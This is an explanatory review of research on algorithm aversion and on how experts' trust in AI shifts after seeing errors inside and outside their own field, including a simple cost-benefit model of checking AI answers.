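The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are older than today's chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real past applicants and predicted how each applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts.

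The first study had 361 participants. Before the main task, the researchers randomly assigned them to see how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate their own were, both, or neither. Everyone then made ten forecasts for a bonus of up to $10 and had to decide in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten.

The model's estimates were off by 22 percentile points on average, and the participants' by 27. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

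Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, even though the human forecasts were off by almost twice as much as the model's. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, but they were more willing to bet on the model against someone else than against themselves. The researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts an algorithm threatens to replace, which would include many professionals.

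Greater confidence in their own judgement also made people use the model less, even when they trusted it no less. In one of the studies, some participants earned money for every forecast within 20 percentile points of the truth, which is an easy target. They chose the model less often than participants with stricter targets. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves. Experts working in their own field might turn down AI for the same reason.

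These participants were mostly students and online workers, and they had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. A chatbot's user can keep the good parts of an answer and correct the rest. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That fits professionals like King, the evaluator who corrects every draft he gets from AI but keeps asking for more.

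### Experts discount advice before seeing it fail

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer it to human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved their estimates towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate that was one pound off, and then guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, but 30% if they thought it came from other people.

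When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 people from an online panel with 70 national security professionals, most of them employees or contractors of the US government. Each participant estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events in world affairs and business. Two of the questions were whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017 and whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016.

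The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, giving advice less than the 30% weight typical in such research. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals did worse than the lay people with algorithmic advice because they used it so little.

Nobody in this experiment had seen the algorithm fail, so its errors cannot explain why the professionals discounted its advice. A dislike of algorithms cannot explain it either, because they also discounted advice from people and seem to have been reluctant to take advice from anyone. The Danish physicians who ignored an AI tool also had not seen it make mistakes, although they did use a familiar test.

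The comparison has weaknesses. The professionals were older than the lay people and almost all male, so the groups differed in more than expertise. Accuracy was compared on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The main result also covers all four questions, only two of which were close to the professionals' work, so it doesn't show that experts discount advice more inside their field than outside it.

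Professional training does not always make people warier of algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. In rounds where people could easily check the answer by eye, the cadets failed to follow an algorithm's correct advice 44.4% of the time, and the public 45.1%. But cadets are still in training, and some may have misread the picture rather than distrusted the advice.

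### Mistakes that a person would not make

Errors on easy tasks damage a tool's reputation more than errors on hard ones. A person who can't add 7 and 5 is unlikely to solve an equation, so failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability in people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people reason about AI in the same way, which they call "human projection". But AI can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at tasks they find hard.

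One of the model's two parts describes how people judge ability. People expect an agent to succeed more often when it is more able or the task is easier, and they lower their estimate of its ability more when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one. Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 80%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability.

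The other part describes how people guess what AI finds difficult:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes that a task is exactly as hard for AI as it is for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. It got 82% right, and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. But the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and only 65% of the hardest.

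Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their prediction for another. The estimates imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Projection can therefore make people too wary of AI, but it can also make them too trusting, for example when AI solves a problem their colleagues couldn't.

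**All-or-nothing adoption.** Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out what projection does to a manager who must choose between AI and people for an easy task and a hard one. They looked for stable choices, meaning that the choice is the best one given the manager's beliefs, and those beliefs are the best explanation of the results the manager sees. If λ is 1, three things follow:

- **Using AI for neither task is always stable.** The manager never sees AI at work, so nothing corrects a low opinion of it.
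- **Using AI for only one task is never stable.** If AI beats people at that task, the manager concludes that it is more able than people in general and gives it the other task too. If it does worse than people, the manager stops using it altogether.
- **Using AI for both tasks is stable only if its combined record is good enough.** It can still be worse than people at one of them.

The manager therefore makes the wrong choice whenever the best policy is to use AI for one task and people for the other. In an experiment with 117 participants, people solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while AI solved 66% of each. Giving AI only the harder problems would yield the best average success rate, 72%, compared with 66% for giving AI everything and about 50% for giving people everything.

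Participants first worked through 60 problems one at a time, choosing AI or a person for each and seeing whether the answer was right. They then made a final choice for each type of problem. Some participants dealt with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the rest, the researchers called the same AI a "black box" and removed every human reference.

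| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the harder problems only | 55% | 73% |

A human-like presentation made people more likely to hand everything over to AI. But even in the Morgan group, most participants made the mixed choice that the theory rules out, which means few can have been projecting fully. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who handed everything over to AI, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged which problems people find harder.

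The researchers also tested projection on Dewey, a real chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have written or checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. The researchers paired useless answers that other parents had rated equally unhelpful but not equally reasonable. For example, one user who asked which brand of car seat to buy got advice on where in the car to install it, while another got advice on brands of baby food. Each participant saw either the more reasonable mistakes or the less reasonable ones.

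The less reasonable mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or one to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That is only about 15 people and six people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

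These participants needed no special training to see that an answer about baby food was useless. But experts may find more mistakes unreasonable than other people do. When ChatGPT listed the causes of the wrong type of acidosis, a toxicologist could see a beginner's mistake where most readers would see an understandable slip, if they noticed it at all. The error might then reduce the toxicologist's trust in the chatbot more than it reduces theirs. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this, but researchers could by showing the same useless answers to specialists and lay people.

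Their theory also fits only half of the popular claim. It predicts that people who judge AI by a single level of ability will use it less for every task after a foolish mistake, not just for the kind of task it got wrong. But the theory covers tasks within one domain, and people's beliefs about AI may not carry over to another.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 US adults each saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

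Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One | 27 cents |
| Three | 24 cents |
| Five | 21 cents |

More errors lowered the average bid by six cents, although the average value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. Using it is worth 45 cents on average if it works nine times out of ten, and 25 cents if it works half the time. Participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have expected different results from the ones they had seen. Even so, there is no sign in the bids that people overreacted to errors.

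The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors as long as they can learn it. The pattern in their experiment was easy to see because all the failures were at one end of the scale, whereas Dewey's mistakes must have seemed much harder to predict.

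If this explanation is right, experience in a field could make AI's errors less of a deterrent. A tax adviser who knows that a chatbot explains rules well but applies recent changes badly can use it for the first task and not the second. That would also help explain why developers use AI so heavily for code they know well.

Outside the laboratory, many people keep trusting AI after they see its errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. Among the 187 who used LLMs, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Those who reported no change may include people who had never noticed a hallucination, since only 68% said they had experienced one. Some of those who reported a significant loss hadn't known about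 hallucinations until the survey showed them an example.

About one in nine participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. This person may use AI less for professional work because mistakes there have worse consequences, even if they are no more common.

People's opinions of AI also don't always match what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A survey in which experts complain about AI's errors therefore can't show by itself that they use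 it less.

### What employees who don't use AI give as their reasons

Surveys of non-users cover a wider range of reasons than these experiments do. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports why employees in a February 2026 Gallup survey didn't use AI, or used it infrequently, even though their employer made it available.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
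| They worry about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| They are ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| They don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |

Employees could give more than one reason. AI users and non-users differ most on ethics and usefulness, and least on privacy, which seems to worry both groups. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* adds that some non-users were afraid of being replaced or felt unprepared.

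In his article on late 2025, Kemp wrote that lack of usefulness was the most common barrier to individual AI use. But in the February results, non-users chose each of the other three reasons in the table more often. Gallup may have grouped the reasons differently or asked another question. Usefulness is a major barrier, but its rank depends on how Gallup asks about it.

These answers don't show how many people gave up on AI because they saw it make mistakes. A pharmacist who has caught a chatbot recommending the wrong dose might say AI can't assist with her work, but so might a roofer who has never tried it. Someone might oppose AI on ethical grounds because they think it is wrong to use an unreliable tool in patient care, or because they are concerned about artists' copyright. Gallup also surveyed employees in general, and many of the non-users are not experts in the sense used here.

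The most common reason for not using AI at work is a preference for the current way of working, which people can have even if AI makes no mistakes. An accountant with a reliable spreadsheet may see no reason to learn a new method, however accurate it is. Still, people who have never used AI at work may have seen its mistakes at home or in the news.

Employers also influence use. In organisations that provide AI tools, 88% of employees who strongly agreed that AI fits well with their systems used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of the rest. The figures for clear AI policies were 68% and 47%. Some of the causation may run the other way, because people who use AI every day are more likely to know their employer's policy. But a rule can stop people from using even an accurate tool, as when a bank forbids its analysts to put client data into a chatbot.

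### Checking, liability and professional pride

Experts may tire of AI advice even when it is always sound. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The advice was appropriate every time, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less and less of the advice as the experiment went on.

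The researchers think these participants grew tired of comparing the advice with their own judgement. To test this, they gave some people a version that offered no advice on randomly chosen decisions and told them it advised only selectively. This reduced the decline among self-rated experts, who also accepted more of the advice they received. The advice was no better, so the improvement must have come from how people experienced the tool. Non-experts tended to accept less advice from the selective version, perhaps because they had been relying on the advice.

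These experts had rated their own expertise, and some may have been overconfident. But the researchers also cite a study of working radiologists, in which two of three departments found AI results so demanding to deal with that they stopped considering them.

How hard an answer is to check depends on the tool's design as well as its accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on hallucinations, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A hurried doctor may doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject it without checking. The review found that people tend to rely less on wrong answers when they see cited sources or inconsistencies. Explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, as in the tutoring study. Sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can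 make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that no study had varied the subject of the answers to see whether people scrutinise some subjects more than others. So there is little experimental evidence on whether people check medical answers more carefully than, say, travel advice, let alone whether doctors do.

Errors have more serious consequences for professionals and organisations because they can be held liable for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts have likewise held lawyers responsible for failing to verify citations that AI invented. A lawyer who asks AI about a client's appeal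 therefore takes a risk that does not arise when asking about a film.

Professional pride can keep people from using a tool even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes better than clinical experts did. According to an account that Logg and colleagues quote, clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief".

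Some people also want to do the work themselves, which is why one participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues avoided ChatGPT while studying. Professionals may feel the same about the part of the job they trained for, such as a historian's interpretation of a letter, and welcome help with the rest. They would then use AI less for the main work of their field than for other tasks, as the popular claim predicts, but not because of AI's errors.

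### A simple model of when AI is worth using

A simple calculation shows how several of these reasons can combine. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that the value of using AI for a task, compared with doing it without AI, is

value = *p* · *b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) · *L* − *k*

where

- *p* is the probability that the AI's answer is right
- *b* is the gain from a right answer, such as time saved
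- *d* is the chance that the user catches a wrong answer
- *L* is the loss from a wrong answer that the user misses
- *k* is the cost of checking the answer

The formula for developers' time assumed that checking catches every mistake. This one includes the harm done by mistakes that get through.

Suppose that AI is right 90% of the time both inside and outside an expert's field, and that a missed error costs 100 in either. In their own field, experts catch 90% of errors, but a right answer is worth only 10 to them because they could have done the task quickly themselves. They also check thoroughly, at a cost of 8. The value is

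0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 − 8 = 9 − 1 − 8 = 0

Outside their field, they catch only 30% of errors, but a right answer is worth 40 because they would struggle to find it on their own. They can do only a superficial check, at a cost of 5. The value is

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 36 − 7 − 5 = 24

The expert has good reason to use AI outside their field but none to use it at work, even though it is equally accurate in both and the expert knows this. Experts can therefore use AI less in their own field even if they have no algorithm aversion or "amnesia" and don't misjudge AI.

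With the same numbers, checking is worthwhile in the expert's own field but not outside it. A check prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*) · *d* · *L*. In the field, this is 9 and the check costs 8; outside it, the loss prevented is 3 and the check costs 5. Skipping the check outside the field therefore raises the value of using AI there from 24 to 26. An expert who checks every answer in their own field and accepts most answers outside it could look like Crichton's newspaper reader while remembering every error.

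Errors still matter in this model, because nobody would check AI's work if it were always right and everyone knew it. But an expert doesn't have to see a mistake to take on the work of checking, since knowing that mistakes are possible is reason enough. In this model, the popular claim is right that unreliability makes AI less attractive, but wrong about how it does so.

Other numbers give different results, and *b* can be large in an expert's own field. A mathematician stuck on an open problem might gain far more from a right answer there than from a good recipe. Checking can also be easy. If a programmer can test an answer with 1 unit of effort instead of 8, the value in the example rises from 0 to 7. This fits the heavy use of AI among developers, even those who distrust it.

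The result also depends on what experts believe about *p*. Suppose an expert sees a few foolish mistakes and concludes that AI is right only 70% of the time. The value of using it in the expert's own field then seems to be 7 − 3 − 8 = −4. Giving it up is good calibration if AI really is right 70% of the time on the questions this expert asks, but algorithm aversion if the true figure is still 90% and the expert would gain from using it. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from surveys of use, because the expert behaves the same way in both.

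Experts can make the opposite mistake outside their field. If AI is right only 60% of the time there, using it is worth 24 − 28 − 5 = −9, but an expert who assumes it is right 90% of the time will still expect to gain 24.

The table changes one number at a time in the expert's own field.

| Change in the expert's own field | Value of using AI |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| AI is right 99% of the time instead of 90% | 1.8 |
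| Checking costs 4 instead of 8 | 4 |
| A missed error costs 500 instead of 100 | −4 |

In this example, halving the effort of checking helps the expert more than eliminating nine-tenths of AI's errors, as long as the expert keeps checking just as thoroughly. Researchers could test whether this holds in practice by giving some professionals a more accurate tool and others a tool whose answers are quicker to check. If the second group's use rose more, the effort of checking would be a bigger obstacle than the errors.

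## Do experts trust AI more outside their own field?

Experts often find AI more useful outside their own field, but there is little evidence that they trust it more there. In the worked example above, AI was worth using outside an expert's field but not inside it, even though the expert thought it equally accurate in both. For similar reasons, the fact that doctors use AI more in private than at work is only weak evidence of greater trust. To show greater trust, researchers would have to find that experts expect AI to be right more often outside their field, or accept more of its answers there when checking is equally easy.

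### Researchers who work in two fields

Hayati and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they followed the same 15 researchers in a primary and a secondary discipline. 80% were highly confident in their knowledge of their primary discipline, but only about 27% were in their knowledge of their secondary one.

Participants valued AI most in the fields where they were least able to check its answers. An operations researcher found "not much new information" in its answers on operations management, but said that on labour economics it was "also educating me". A sociologist learned little from it about cultural sociology, but in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, found unfamiliar concepts to search for. AI gave an organic chemist a possible explanation from cell biology for one of her results, and she used it in the discussion section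 of her manuscript.

Two participants, the chemist and a machine-learning specialist new to virology, had trouble judging information they were less equipped to verify. The machine-learning specialist admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area".

This situation is common, though Hayati and colleagues call it an "expertise paradox". Someone who needs a translator from Hungarian usually can't check the translation either. People look for help with things they don't know, so they can value AI highly in an unfamiliar field without trusting it much.

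In their primary field, participants had less to gain. Three of their goals involved work without precedent, and they judged that all three had failed. A chemist who makes new molecules said ChatGPT could not offer very useful suggestions for most of that work. Errors mattered too. A participant who proves theorems said a proof might have eight pieces, and small mistakes in one would "break everything".

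In the interviews, participants were more critical of AI in their primary field. But they don't seem to have simply accepted its answers in their secondary field. In the chat logs, they often rephrased their questions, asked for clarification or probed an answer further there, and did relatively little of this in their primary field. Some of these follow-up questions may have been checks, and others attempts to understand an unfamiliar subject.

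The study had only 15 participants, and 13 were doctoral students, so even in their primary field many had less experience than the doctors and lawyers in other studies. Nobody checked whether the AI's answers were correct, so a participant who missed a false statement in their secondary field could have rated the exchange as a success.

### People who distrust unfamiliar information

In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI. The workers generally trusted AI when it reworked material they had already checked, and distrusted it when it gave them information they didn't know. This seems to contradict the popular claim that experts trust AI more outside their own field.

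One participant found AI "always really great" at improving the language of a text whose content was already clear, but said it always got some scientific facts wrong. Another complained that it "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". Participants therefore spent extra time verifying its output, but were less careful about checking what people told them. One participant assumed a supervisor must be right because "he is much, much smarter than I am".

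Despite their distrust, 13 of the 14 asked AI about things they didn't know. One had switched from search engines to AI because it could answer follow-up questions.

These interviews do not compare people's own field with other fields. AI may be better at editing a familiar text than at supplying new facts. New information can be about a person's own field, as when a tax lawyer asks about a ruling from last week. The participants may also have described themselves as more careful than they are.

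In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company doing the same data-science task. Participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used the task to assess job applicants.

The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute. Without direction, the agent tended to create one from the same information it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then uses meeting attendance to predict who will leave. The predictions will match the labels almost perfectly, but they won't show who really leaves. Of the 15 submissions that included a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

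Before the task, participants answered questions about their experience in data science and their trust in AI for such work. People with more expertise tended to trust AI more, with a correlation of 0.51. Ma and colleagues placed seven of the eight experts in the higher-trust group, compared with seven of the 12 novices. If people generally trusted AI more outside their own field, we would expect the novices to trust it more than the experts did.

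But part of this correlation may come from how the researchers measured expertise. Their index included how often people used AI for data science, so enthusiastic users would tend to score higher on both expertise and trust. The study also compared different people. A designer who distrusts AI in data science may distrust it just as much in design, and the researchers didn't ask about that.

The designer who was least comfortable delegating work to AI relied on it without trusting it. She said she didn't know how to do one part of the task, so "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The researchers scored her submitted work as 63% complete, but she rated her confidence in it at one out of five. Someone who saw only that she relied on AI in an unfamiliar field might have concluded that she trusted it.

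Distrusting AI doesn't give people the knowledge to find mistakes. Two of the experts realised that their model was circular, but none of the novices did. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work, but the graders did not rate it as more complete or valid.

Ma and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's own occupation. Most workplace use therefore seems to fall within people's occupations, but so do most of the tasks they have to do.

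### Why mistaken trust may last longer in an unfamiliar field

Experts can often tell immediately that an answer in their own field is wrong, but they may never find out about an error in another field. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested how much this kind of feedback matters.

Participants answered a set of reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then used the fifth conversation to measure how much people still relied on its advice. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

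| How often the assistant persuaded people | After it had always been right | After it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record didn't reliably affect how much people relied on it, and even an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them about half the time.

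Reliance on AI tended to be high at first and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. If experts behave the same way, they could come to trust AI less in their own field, where they notice errors, than in other fields, where they don't notice them and so keep their initial trust. They wouldn't have to forget or ignore errors they had seen, as the reader does in Crichton's explanation.

Knowing the subject may also help people resist a false argument. The assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood, but only if participants were already very confident in their first answer. Experts are more likely to be that confident in their own field, though they can still be wrong.

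These participants were not experts, and an assistant that is always wrong is unrealistic. An AI that is right nine times out of ten would give people fewer errors to learn from, but trusting it would also do less harm.

People get some feedback even outside their own field. King could taste the batter he made with Perplexity's advice, and a traveller will discover that a museum is closed. But an evaluator who relies on a faulty summary of an unfamiliar literature may never learn of the mistake. Experts' trust in AI outside their field may depend on how quickly they see the consequences of a wrong answer, and not only on how well they know the subject.

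### What one answer changes

An expert could apply what they have learned about AI at work even in a field where nobody corrects its mistakes. Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from a single answer, using the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

The 18,972 judgements covered 79 tasks, including mathematics, literature, law and reasoning puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not carry over any belief from one question to the other.

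To find out which answers do change beliefs, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements and used it to predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change if the first answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. These figures may be too high because the judgements overrepresent pairs that changed people's minds, but they suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones.

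Beliefs also seem to carry over more between related subjects. The model predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would probably not change their expectations about arithmetic.

The difficulty of the question also matters. People are unlikely to change their minds about whether an LLM can answer a complex chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but are more likely to if it gets the basic question wrong. This resembles the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux described. A mistake on an obscure technical point could therefore have little effect on an expert's trust in AI outside their field, while one that seems elementary could have more.

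People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct answer. In one example, participants who saw an LLM answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. The models in this study are now out of date, and people's expectations may have changed as they gained experience with AI. Vafa and colleagues suggest repeating the survey over time for this reason.

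### What ten answers change

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found clear carry-over between tasks when people had more experience with an assistant. They recruited 240 US adults to work on three tasks with a simulated AI whose accuracy they fixed in advance.

| Task | Share of AI answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Finding grammar errors | 30% |
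| Planning a one-day trip | 60% |
| Answering questions about pictures | 90% |

Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In every round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They also gave this estimate at the start of each task, before seeing any of the AI's answers.

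When people ended one task with a belief 10 percentage points higher, they tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers estimated a carry-over of 0.296 points per point of belief in their main calculation and 0.432 in a simpler one.

Suppose that one person finishes the first task believing the AI is right 80% of the time, and another finishes it believing 50%. The expected difference between their starting beliefs in the next task is

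30 × 0.296 ≈ 9 points, or 30 × 0.432 ≈ 13 points

If the less trusting person starts the new task at 60%, we would expect the other to start at about 69% to 73%. Most of the original gap disappears, but 30% to 43% of it remains, so the "amnesia" is only partial.

Some of this may reflect personality rather than experience, because an optimistic person might give high estimates for every task. The main calculation adjusts for stable differences between people, which may be why it gives the lower figure. But when Biswas and colleagues left participants' reported beliefs out of the calculation, they found that the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted participants' starting belief in the next one. Because the task order was random, this suggests that experience with the AI affected what people expected of it next.

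Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If an expert behaved the same way, an error at work that should lower their estimate of AI's accuracy by 10 points would lower it by about five, and only about 1.5 to 2 points of that would carry over to another task. An observer could easily miss such a small change and conclude that the expert had forgotten the error.

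As in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants relied on the AI less when they were more confident in themselves, even if they thought it was equally accurate.

### Why both results can be true

Vafa and colleagues found no change in belief for most random pairs of questions, while Biswas and colleagues found carry-over between tasks as different as grammar and travel. The two results are compatible, partly because the participants saw different amounts of evidence. One answer may not change someone's mind, but the effects of ten can add up. If seven of the ten have no effect on what a person expects in another subject, and the other three each lower the estimate by three points, the estimate still falls by nine points.

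The two studies also asked people to predict different things. Vafa and colleagues showed people the exact question the LLM would answer, so they could judge how hard it looked. Biswas and colleagues asked people what they believed about the AI before seeing it attempt the new task, so they had to rely more on their general impression of the assistant. Experts may also rely on a general impression outside their own field, where it is hard to tell an easy question from a difficult one.

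Neither study recruited experts. Experts might generalise from an AI's mistake more than other people do, because they can see how serious it is, or they might generalise less, because they think their own subject is unusually hard for AI. A radiologist who sees a chatbot misread a scan might conclude that it can't be trusted with anything, or might still trust it to write a rental contract because that doesn't take years of training, as reading scans does.

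Participants using the simulated assistant also received the correct answers throughout, feedback that people often don't get in an unfamiliar field. Ten rounds of feedback can reduce a 10-point error in a first impression, but without feedback the error may remain.

### How long people remember errors

Forgetting is unlikely to explain weak carry-over, at least over a few minutes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues used a betting game to study how trust recovers after an AI makes mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the result.

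For the first ten questions, the AI's confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. Some participants then saw five wrong answers with high confidence ratings, before the AI returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. These participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for those who saw no such errors. They were also less accurate at judging whether answers were right (78% compared with 89%).

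In a comparison of different numbers of errors, the effect lasted through at least 25 normal answers. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident mistakes were still betting 5.3 cents, while the others were betting 6.8 cents.

The bets measure trust only indirectly, because people were betting on their own judgement of each answer, and someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet a lot. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether an expert who sees a mistake at work still remembers it days later when using AI for something else. But the results do make it less likely that people who see an error return to full trust at the very next question, as Crichton's newspaper reader did when he turned the page.

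### From one AI system to another

An expert may also use different AI systems in different fields. A lawyer might use a legal research tool at work and a general chatbot at home, and could reasonably think that the research tool's mistakes have no bearing on the chatbot's reliability. But experiments suggest that people often let one AI system's mistakes affect how they judge another.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes research by Longoni and colleagues, who found that an AI's failure affected people's opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected their opinions of other people. The researchers called this "algorithmic transference". Biswas and colleagues cite another experiment, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

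Moral judgements spread in a similar way. Biswas and colleagues summarise experiments from *The AI Double Standard* in which participants saw an AI or a person cause harm. Distrust spread more strongly from the one AI to all AIs than from the one person to other people. But someone can think an AI behaves badly and still expect it to get the right answer, so this is weaker evidence about trust in its accuracy.

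If experts react the same way, a lawyer who catches a legal research tool inventing a case might trust the chatbot at home less, even though another company made it. Under the popular claim, the lawyer would trust the chatbot as much as before. The effect may weaken as people learn how AI systems differ, because someone who regularly uses several chatbots and knows each one's faults has less reason to blame all AI for one mistake than someone who thinks of "AI" as one thing.

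### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given the same experts AI answers with known errors both inside and outside their own field. Studies of reliance on AI mostly use lay people and online workers, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). In 45% of the studies it reviewed, the tasks were not relevant to the participants' expertise. Only about half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using lay people or such tasks.

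In what is probably the closest study of experts, primary care physicians followed AI advice more often in specialist cases than in primary care cases. But that advice was mostly good, so following it could have been sensible.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined trust in wrong AI answers among people without expertise in the subjects. Participants who said they knew how to solve a problem could check the AI's answer without much help. When they saw a summary of the AI's reasoning, they judged its answers very accurately and rarely trusted a wrong one.

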